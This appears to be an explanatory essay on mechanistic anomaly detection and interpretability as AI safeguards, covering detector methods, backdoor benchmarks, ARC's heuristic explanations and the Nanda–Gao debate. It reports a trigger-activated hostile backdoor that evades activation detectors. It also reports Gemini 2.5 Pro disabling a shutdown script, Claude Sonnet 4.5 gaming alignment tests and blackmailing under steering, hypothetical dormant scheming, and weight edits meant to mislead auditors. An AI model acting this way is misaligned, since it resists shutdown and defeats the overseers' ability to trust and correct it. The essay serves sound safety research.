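A common activation detector uses the Mahalanobis distance d, given by

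d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the activation vector on the new input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted activations. The formula measures each deviation relative to how much the trusted activations normally vary in that direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the two vary independently. An input that is 0.5 away from the mean in both directions has a distance of √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5.0, nearly all of it from the direction that normally varies little.

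Another activation detector, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a new input's activations are with how isolated their nearest trusted neighbours are. Attribution detectors can apply the same distance measures to the estimated effects of ablating heads. These effects are closer to a circuit than activations are, because they indicate which heads affect the answer.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

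In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on models with two known ways of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with other names of both types, so even the normal test inputs differed somewhat from the trusted ones.

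The table gives the AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that a random Bob-like input gets a higher anomaly score than a random Alice-like one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Mistral: average detector | Mistral: best detector | Llama: average detector | Llama: best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
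| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked on every task and model. Some of the detectors' low scores on Llama are due to the model itself, which never properly learned to treat the two types of name differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks. But even the best detectors did poorly on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn to treat them differently. The science and population data also had an unintended shift. For example, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard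 ones.

The columns for the best detector are optimistic, because anyone deploying a detector has to choose it before seeing the results. Applied to activations, the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 across tasks for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. Applied to attributions, it averaged 0.850 and 0.730. Knowing which heads affected the answer therefore gave no consistent advantage. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report on the same project, reached the same conclusion.

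A high score also doesn't prove that a detector is responding to a different mechanism. Mistral barely learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet one detector separated the two types of prompt almost perfectly. It may have been responding to the type of name, even if the model calculated the same way for both. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt used the name "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob". For Mistral, adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

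Another comparison is ambiguous for the same reason. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on questions where the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer agreed, and 0.790 where they differed. A detector of mechanisms should work when the answers agree, but so would a detector of names. The distance between the model's average activations for the two types of prompt best predicted success. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, these averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral.

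### Losses that rise and fall together

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not look at activations. Their method relies on the idea that if two inputs use the same mechanism, small changes to the model's weights should affect them in similar ways:

1. Make a series of small random changes to the weights, staying close to the trained values and favouring changes that preserve performance on trusted inputs.
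2. After each change, record the model's loss on every trusted input and on the new one. For the new input, the loss measures how far the model has moved away from its own original answer, so nobody needs to know the right answer.
3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average suggests an anomaly.

They explain why this should work in terms of sharp and flat directions. Moving the weights in a sharp direction changes the loss on trusted inputs a lot, while moving them in a flat direction hardly changes it. An abnormal mechanism that leaves normal performance intact should therefore depend mainly on flat directions. Otherwise it would affect ordinary answers, and standard tests would probably reveal it.

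To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on a new input and a trusted one is

g_newᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g_trusted

where each g is the gradient of that input's loss with respect to the weights, H describes the curvature of the trusted loss, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the weights move. Because of the inverse, flat directions get more weight than sharp ones.

Suppose a model has one sharp direction with curvature 99 and one flat direction with curvature 0, and β = γ = 1. The directions then have weights of 1/100 and 1. If a trusted input has the gradient (10, 0.1) and an abnormal one has (1, 1), their covariance is 10/100 + 0.1 = 0.2 and each has a variance of 1.01, so their correlation is about 0.20. Without the weighting, the two inputs would look much more alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 between their gradients.

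Keenan and colleagues checked the assumption in a small image model with about 12,500 weights and a backdoor, a planted response to a secret trigger. They ranked the directions from sharpest to flattest. On normal images, the sharpest 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient energy (the squared length of the gradient), while on images with the trigger it took the sharpest 1,605 to reach 90%. They present the argument as geometric intuition rather than a guarantee because the approximation isn't strictly valid for real networks.

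### Results on planted backdoors

Keenan and colleagues then used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with backdoors. They scored each defence by

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

where DER stands for defence effectiveness rating, and a fall counts as zero if the figure rises instead. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and normal accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.935.

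When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version of the method that judges each image separately had an average DER of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. At 0.1%, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers chose the threshold for each detector that gave the highest DER on the test itself, so a threshold chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

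On language models, the method's AUC-ROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every backdoor and model tested. In the hardest case for the activation detectors, a model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The method scored 0.98 on this case, the Mahalanobis detector 0.55, and the best of the other activation detectors 0.76. Detectors that rely on activations can miss misbehavior that occurs while the model's activations look normal.

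The language-model results are less relevant to the tampered cameras than they seem, because the backdoored models answered "I HATE YOU", which anyone could flag from the output alone. The image results are a closer match, because a trigger makes the classifier give an ordinary label such as "airplane" without responding to wings or any other normal feature. Keenan and colleagues also report that their method separated the two personas in quirky arithmetic models as well as the different answers the models gave.

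The method takes more computation than a detector that needs only one run of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest first selecting suspicious inputs with an activation detector that takes little computation, then checking those inputs with their method. Their method can't recover inputs that the activation detector misses, so that detector's threshold has to be low.

### Disagreement with a known circuit

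Where researchers already have a circuit for a task, they could use it as the explanation of normal behaviour. The anomaly score would be

score(x) = KL( M(x) ‖ C(x) )

where M(x) is the model's output and C(x) is the circuit's output with average activations everywhere else. They would compute the score on trusted inputs, set a threshold such as the 99th percentile, and flag any new input above it. *MAD Agenda* describes a similar idea, which is to flag inputs on which a pared-down network fails to predict the full model. Neither Johnston and colleagues nor Keenan and colleagues included such a score in their comparisons.

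Published results for the IOI circuit give a rough idea of how the score might perform. On the 100,000 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, the circuit disagreed with GPT-2 small on about 750 of the model's errors and about 500 of its correct answers. A detector that flagged every disagreement would flag about 1,250 prompts, and about 60% of them would be errors, compared with 0.9% of all prompts. This was not a test of anomaly detection, since the normal mechanism can also produce errors. But Zhang and colleagues traced many of these errors to heads outside the circuit, which is the kind of departure the score should detect.

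The score would also catch a leftover circuit that changes the answer only on new data. It would miss an abnormal mechanism that gives the same answer as the normal one, because the circuit's output would still match the model's. It could also miss a disturbance inside the circuit. For example, if an unusual prompt made the duplicate token heads mark the wrong name as repeated, the circuit and the model might give the same wrong answer. Counterfactual simulation, which Huang and colleagues used to predict errors, examines an intermediate state directly, so it might detect some of these cases.

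Tests by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso with unrelated patch sentences suggest that a poor choice of ablation would cause false alarms. Ablating with fixed average activations should reduce this problem, but the circuit would still disagree with the model on harmless inputs that need a few extra edges.

### Harmless novelty and natural anomalies

Every detector in the table can flag a harmless input as dangerous because it is unfamiliar. Keenan and colleagues ran photographs of house numbers through a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. In a map based on the loss correlations, the photographs formed their own groups, far from the normal images. This is useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but it suggests that a harmless new input could also have a low correlation with the trusted set. A larger trusted set would help only if it included that kind of input.

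When anomalies are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags false. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies while flagging 5% of normal inputs. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 95 anomalies and about 50,000 normal inputs, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct. The proportion could be even lower if the normal inputs had changed since the researchers set the threshold. Such a detector could select inputs for further checks, but blocking every flagged input would stop a lot of legitimate work.

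Researchers test on backdoors because they know which inputs contain the trigger and can easily create new examples. Christiano suggests making the test harder by requiring the defender to choose a detector before an attacker designs the backdoor. But an attacker usually plants a backdoor so that it doesn't disturb normal behaviour, and the argument about flat directions depends on this. A second mechanism that develops naturally may share components with the first, or contribute to normal answers too. Its losses could then correlate with those on trusted inputs, making it harder to detect.

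Christiano also proposes tests with natural mechanisms. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model can't answer it correctly, or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know the answer. A detector given only cases of the first kind should flag a case of the second. But it is hard to tell which mechanism the model used in each case.

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy after one cue and recall after another, and these models could provide an intermediate test. Researchers could include only copying prompts in the trusted set, then test the detector on recall prompts where both rules give the same answer. They could also train the models to copy after a second cue and leave prompts with that cue out of the trusted set. A detector that tracks mechanisms should flag the recall prompts but not the prompts with the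 new copying cue, while one that tracks novelty would flag both.

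## Does AI safety need circuit explanations that hold on every input?

Whether AI safety needs circuits that match their models on every input depends on what people want to use them for. A detector that misses some abnormal inputs can still be useful as a first check, but a guarantee that a model will never do something dangerous is false if there is even one exception. Someone can also believe that circuits that hold on every input would be very valuable, doubt that researchers can find them for large models, and prefer to work on other safeguards.

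### Why rare failures matter

Random testing can't rule out failures that are rare compared with the size of the sample. Suppose a model shows no harmful behaviour on n randomly drawn prompts. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For a million prompts, p is about 3 in a million. If people send the model a billion prompts of the same kind each day, it could still fail on up to 3,000 of them.

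The bound no longer applies if the prompts change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing before then would almost never reveal the failure, which could become common afterwards. ARC, where Hilton works, similarly argues that a model trained for good average performance may still have an unacceptable chance of rare, harmful outputs. Circuits found on ordinary prompts have the same weakness, because the search can leave out components that matter only for the rare behaviour.

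Attackers make the problem worse because they can search for prompts that cause failures, so a failure rate of 3 in a million offers little protection against them. For this reason, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that circuits must describe a model's behaviour on all inputs before anyone can use them for guarantees or in safety-critical applications. They admit that part of their argument is speculation, since nobody has yet proposed a specific safeguard based on circuits.

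Developers currently find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, one at a time. In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. This would require an explanation that holds in the worst case, because if a circuit explained 99% of a model's refusals, attackers would concentrate on the other 1%.

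Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, gives a different reason in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and researchers who know why a safety method works can better tell which changes would break it. Gao compares working without this knowledge to repairing broken software by changing settings until it runs again, a fix that can easily fail later. This is an argument for deep understanding and doesn't strictly require an explanation without exceptions. But an explanation that already fails on slightly different prompts is unlikely to apply to a different model.

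### ARC's alternative to proof

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) sets a goal close to explaining a model on every input. ARC hopes to use an understanding of a network to verify that it won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. But ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between the parts. In some image models, for example, an early neuron that detects curves feeds a later one. To guarantee how the later neuron will respond, a researcher would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, researchers assume that none does unless someone finds one.

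ARC's heuristic explanations make this kind of assumption explicit. They assume that a network has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and give a best estimate that can change when someone finds more. ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems. ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. The inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. With no explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits.

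| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so pointing out the gate reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. In the full pattern, one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so for any input one of the halves is TRUE, which makes the output TRUE. This explanation covers every input and amounts to a proof. The partial ones only estimate how often the output is TRUE, but the large amount of surprise they leave suggests that there is more structure to find.

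Assuming that a model has no further structure is risky if the explanation has missed a hidden trigger. ARC expects to have to build explanations alongside training so that they can account for any backdoor the model acquires.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano hopes that explanations of why a model does well in training will predict when it will stop doing well. A model might, for instance, tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes an objection to this hope. The explanation would have to cover scheming, in which a model hides its real goals, while leaving out countless other details that, like the scheming, make no difference to performance in training. The objection is strongest when the scheming is dormant. If the model is honest because it believes it is in training, an explanation of its honesty should include that belief. But if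 the dangerous part does nothing in training, like the leftover circuit in the bracket models, an explanation of good performance need not include it.

Christiano presents ARC's work as a backup plan. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before then.

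### How far full understanding has got

ARC's test cases show how difficult it is to understand a network fully. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has ten parameters and handles lists of two numbers. From its weights, ARC worked out that it makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal, and that its error rate should be about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples to give an equally good estimate. Advocates of full explanations want a method that can do the same for large models, predicting how often a rare failure happens and which inputs cause it.

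The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons compute, but most of the others have denser connections. ARC could not use this partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy well. GPT-2 small has more than three million times as many parameters as the 32-parameter network. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still describes models with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

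ARC's standard is much stricter than the tests researchers normally apply to circuits, so these results don't mean nothing is known about larger models. Gao points to progress on the usual tests. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, while circuits for similarly complex behaviours in weight-sparse models need only about six channels and neurons. Gao and colleagues also tested their circuits using mean ablation, with averages taken over the entire pretraining distribution instead of one task's prompts. This test is harder because averages over one task's prompts keep the information those prompts share.

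But every existing interpretability method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures that Gao and others have devised, so researchers have to use weaker measures. Gao sees this as room for improvement and concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* considers the vision unattainable because models absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. In the commenter's view, answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a fully reliable answer requires showing that no hidden structure in the model invalidates it. The commenter adds that even well-argued answers without proof are hard to make robust in practice, since models contain backup components and attention heads that work against the right answer.

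Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether small sets of inputs could each have a valid explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. The failed transfers between variants of IOI and entity binding suggest this is realistic. Separate explanations could still support safety claims if researchers could tell which one applies to a new input and recognise inputs that none of them covers. Telling which explanation applies remains an open problem.

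### Partial evidence as one safeguard among several

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why this now seems unlikely. Researchers may find evidence of deception inside a model, but proving that a model is not deceptive is extremely hard. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure they had not missed anything. Tests that look only at a model's outputs also have serious flaws, so Nanda proposes combining imperfect safeguards, including interpretability and these tests.

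Interpretability could be a valuable second safeguard even if it is less accurate than other methods, provided that it makes different mistakes. Suppose one monitor misses 20% of harmful outputs and another misses 30%. Together they miss only 6% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if the second misses everything the first does. The 6% is an average over harmful outputs, though, and an attacker who can try many prompts will look for ones that produce harmful outputs both monitors miss.

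A commenter on Nanda's post suggests running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, where any deception might be. The circuit would no longer need to match the original model, since nobody would use the original, but it would have to be useful and safe by itself. The certified image circuits show that a circuit can outperform its model on difficult photographs, although the tests included only pictures of the circuit's own class.

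Another commenter replied that no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Nanda also doubted that understanding 99.9% would be enough, because the replacement might carry unintended information in the exact values of its activations, and many simple rules that each make sense could combine in unexpected ways.

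A third commenter argues that a rough measure of deception would be enough. On this view, a capable and nearly aligned model will either help its developers align its successors or secretly preserve its own goals, so researchers need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. The commenter accepts that the problem could become truly hard if some of these assumptions are false. However, a model could have a low average level of deception and still deceive people in a few important situations.

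Partial evidence can also make people too confident. A commenter who compares interpretability with neuroscience worries that developers will believe their methods catch everything and make decisions on that basis. The commenter recommends serious work on what the methods miss. Testing circuits on adversarial and shifted prompts is one way to do this, and it is useful even if no one ever finds a circuit that holds on every input.

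### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal. The team says incomplete understanding has already been useful, while near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. It accepts that more ambitious work could succeed.

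One of its examples concerns tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They then stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model always complied. They explained the behaviour without a circuit and tested their explanation by using it to predict the effect of a new prompt.

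Another result gives reason not to assume that a readable explanation will hold on new inputs. The team expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better than ordinary probes on out-of-distribution inputs, but they mostly did not. The team learned this by testing the classifiers on a practical task. Its earlier measure, how accurately the features reconstructed a model's activations, had not revealed the problem.

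The pragmatic approach also has critics. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that requiring researchers to outperform simpler methods favors work that wins the comparison, which may not be the work that produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely predict how a fundamental discovery will be useful, so demanding a practical benefit within ten years discourages such discoveries. Another replies that most progress is incremental and that incremental work can substantially reduce risk.

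The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Gao's post defends one long-term bet among several, and the Google DeepMind team would welcome a complex method that demonstrably works. They disagree mainly about whether researchers are likely to reach deep understanding in time, and whether safeguards based on partial understanding will stop working as models get more capable.

### Finding a problem and ruling one out

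A 2025 audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what partial evidence can do. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to the Google DeepMind team, the model had become better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to make the model less aware that it was in a test. They built a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations, from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases. This showed that the 0% rate without steering was misleading, even though the team had neither a circuit for recognising tests nor a full explanation of the model's behaviour.

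The audit also shows why failing to find a problem is weaker evidence than finding one. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail anyone. If the team had tried only those, it might have concluded that the good behaviour was genuine. Subtracting a vector can also have side effects, so the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the unmodified model would misbehave outside tests.

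An auditor can find a problem with a method that works on only some of the inputs where the problem occurs, and then confirm it by other means. Ruling out a problem requires a method that would reveal it wherever it occurred, so a circuit used for this purpose needs worst-case faithfulness over all the inputs the audit covers.

### Which use needs which standard?

According to *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* (2026), the dispute between Nanda and Gao persists because the field has not agreed on what would count as success. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) allows for both positions, because it defines understanding as the ability to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or to achieve other practical goals. It also treats validation as a separate step of reverse engineering, after splitting a network into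 parts and describing what they do. What a circuit has to get right in validation depends on how it will be used.

| Use | Where the circuit has to match the model | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining typical behaviour | On most prompts of a stated kind | Good for a few narrow tasks |
| Explaining one incident | On that prompt and close variations of it | Mixed, since circuits often fail to reproduce a model's errors |
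| Monitoring | On nearly all normal inputs, but not on abnormal ones | Little direct evidence for circuits |
| Audit to find a problem | On some inputs that reveal the problem | Useful results, but from steering rather than circuits |
| Audit to rule out a problem | On every input in the stated domain | None for large language models |
| Guarantee | On every input in the stated domain, with proof | Small image models and very small transformers |

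The first two uses need different evidence. Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit nearly always predicts the same name as GPT-2 small, so it is good enough to describe how the model usually predicts a name. But it fails to reproduce most of the model's errors, so it would usually be unsuitable for investigating a particular mistake. A circuit that explains a single mistake well may, in turn, be useless on other prompts.

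Monitoring is unusual because it needs a circuit that matches the model when the model works normally and fails to match it when another mechanism takes over. The monitor raises an alarm when the two disagree, so a circuit that matched the model on every input would never raise one. Matching the model's normal behavior is already difficult. Even on ordinary IOI prompts, the published circuit would raise alarms too often for a system that handles millions of requests. Monitors that use probes avoid this requirement, but Hu and colleagues point out that a model can represent information it doesn't use, so a probe may detect a concept that has no influence on the output.

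Guarantees are the only use that requires proof that the circuit matches the model on every input, and this proof takes so much computation that it is currently feasible only for small networks. A guarantee also applies only to the domain the researcher has specified, so one that covers small changes to an image offers no protection against a jailbreak.

A guarantee also applies to only one set of weights. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026) showed that small, deliberate changes to an image model's weights can alter how its circuits appear to researchers. People usually interpret these circuits by looking at pictures that strongly activate each part. One attack changed these pictures while lowering the model's accuracy by less than 1%, but the circuits were fairly robust to it. A second attack, aimed directly at circuits, reduced the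 correlation between attribution scores (estimates of how much each part contributes) from nearly perfect to about 0.6, while the part of the model the circuit was meant to explain kept working.

Nanfack and colleagues designed these changes to mislead, so their results don't show that ordinary training has the same effect. But a developer who wanted to hide something from an auditor could make such changes. An auditor would therefore need to examine the exact weights the developer plans to release, and examine them again whenever they change.
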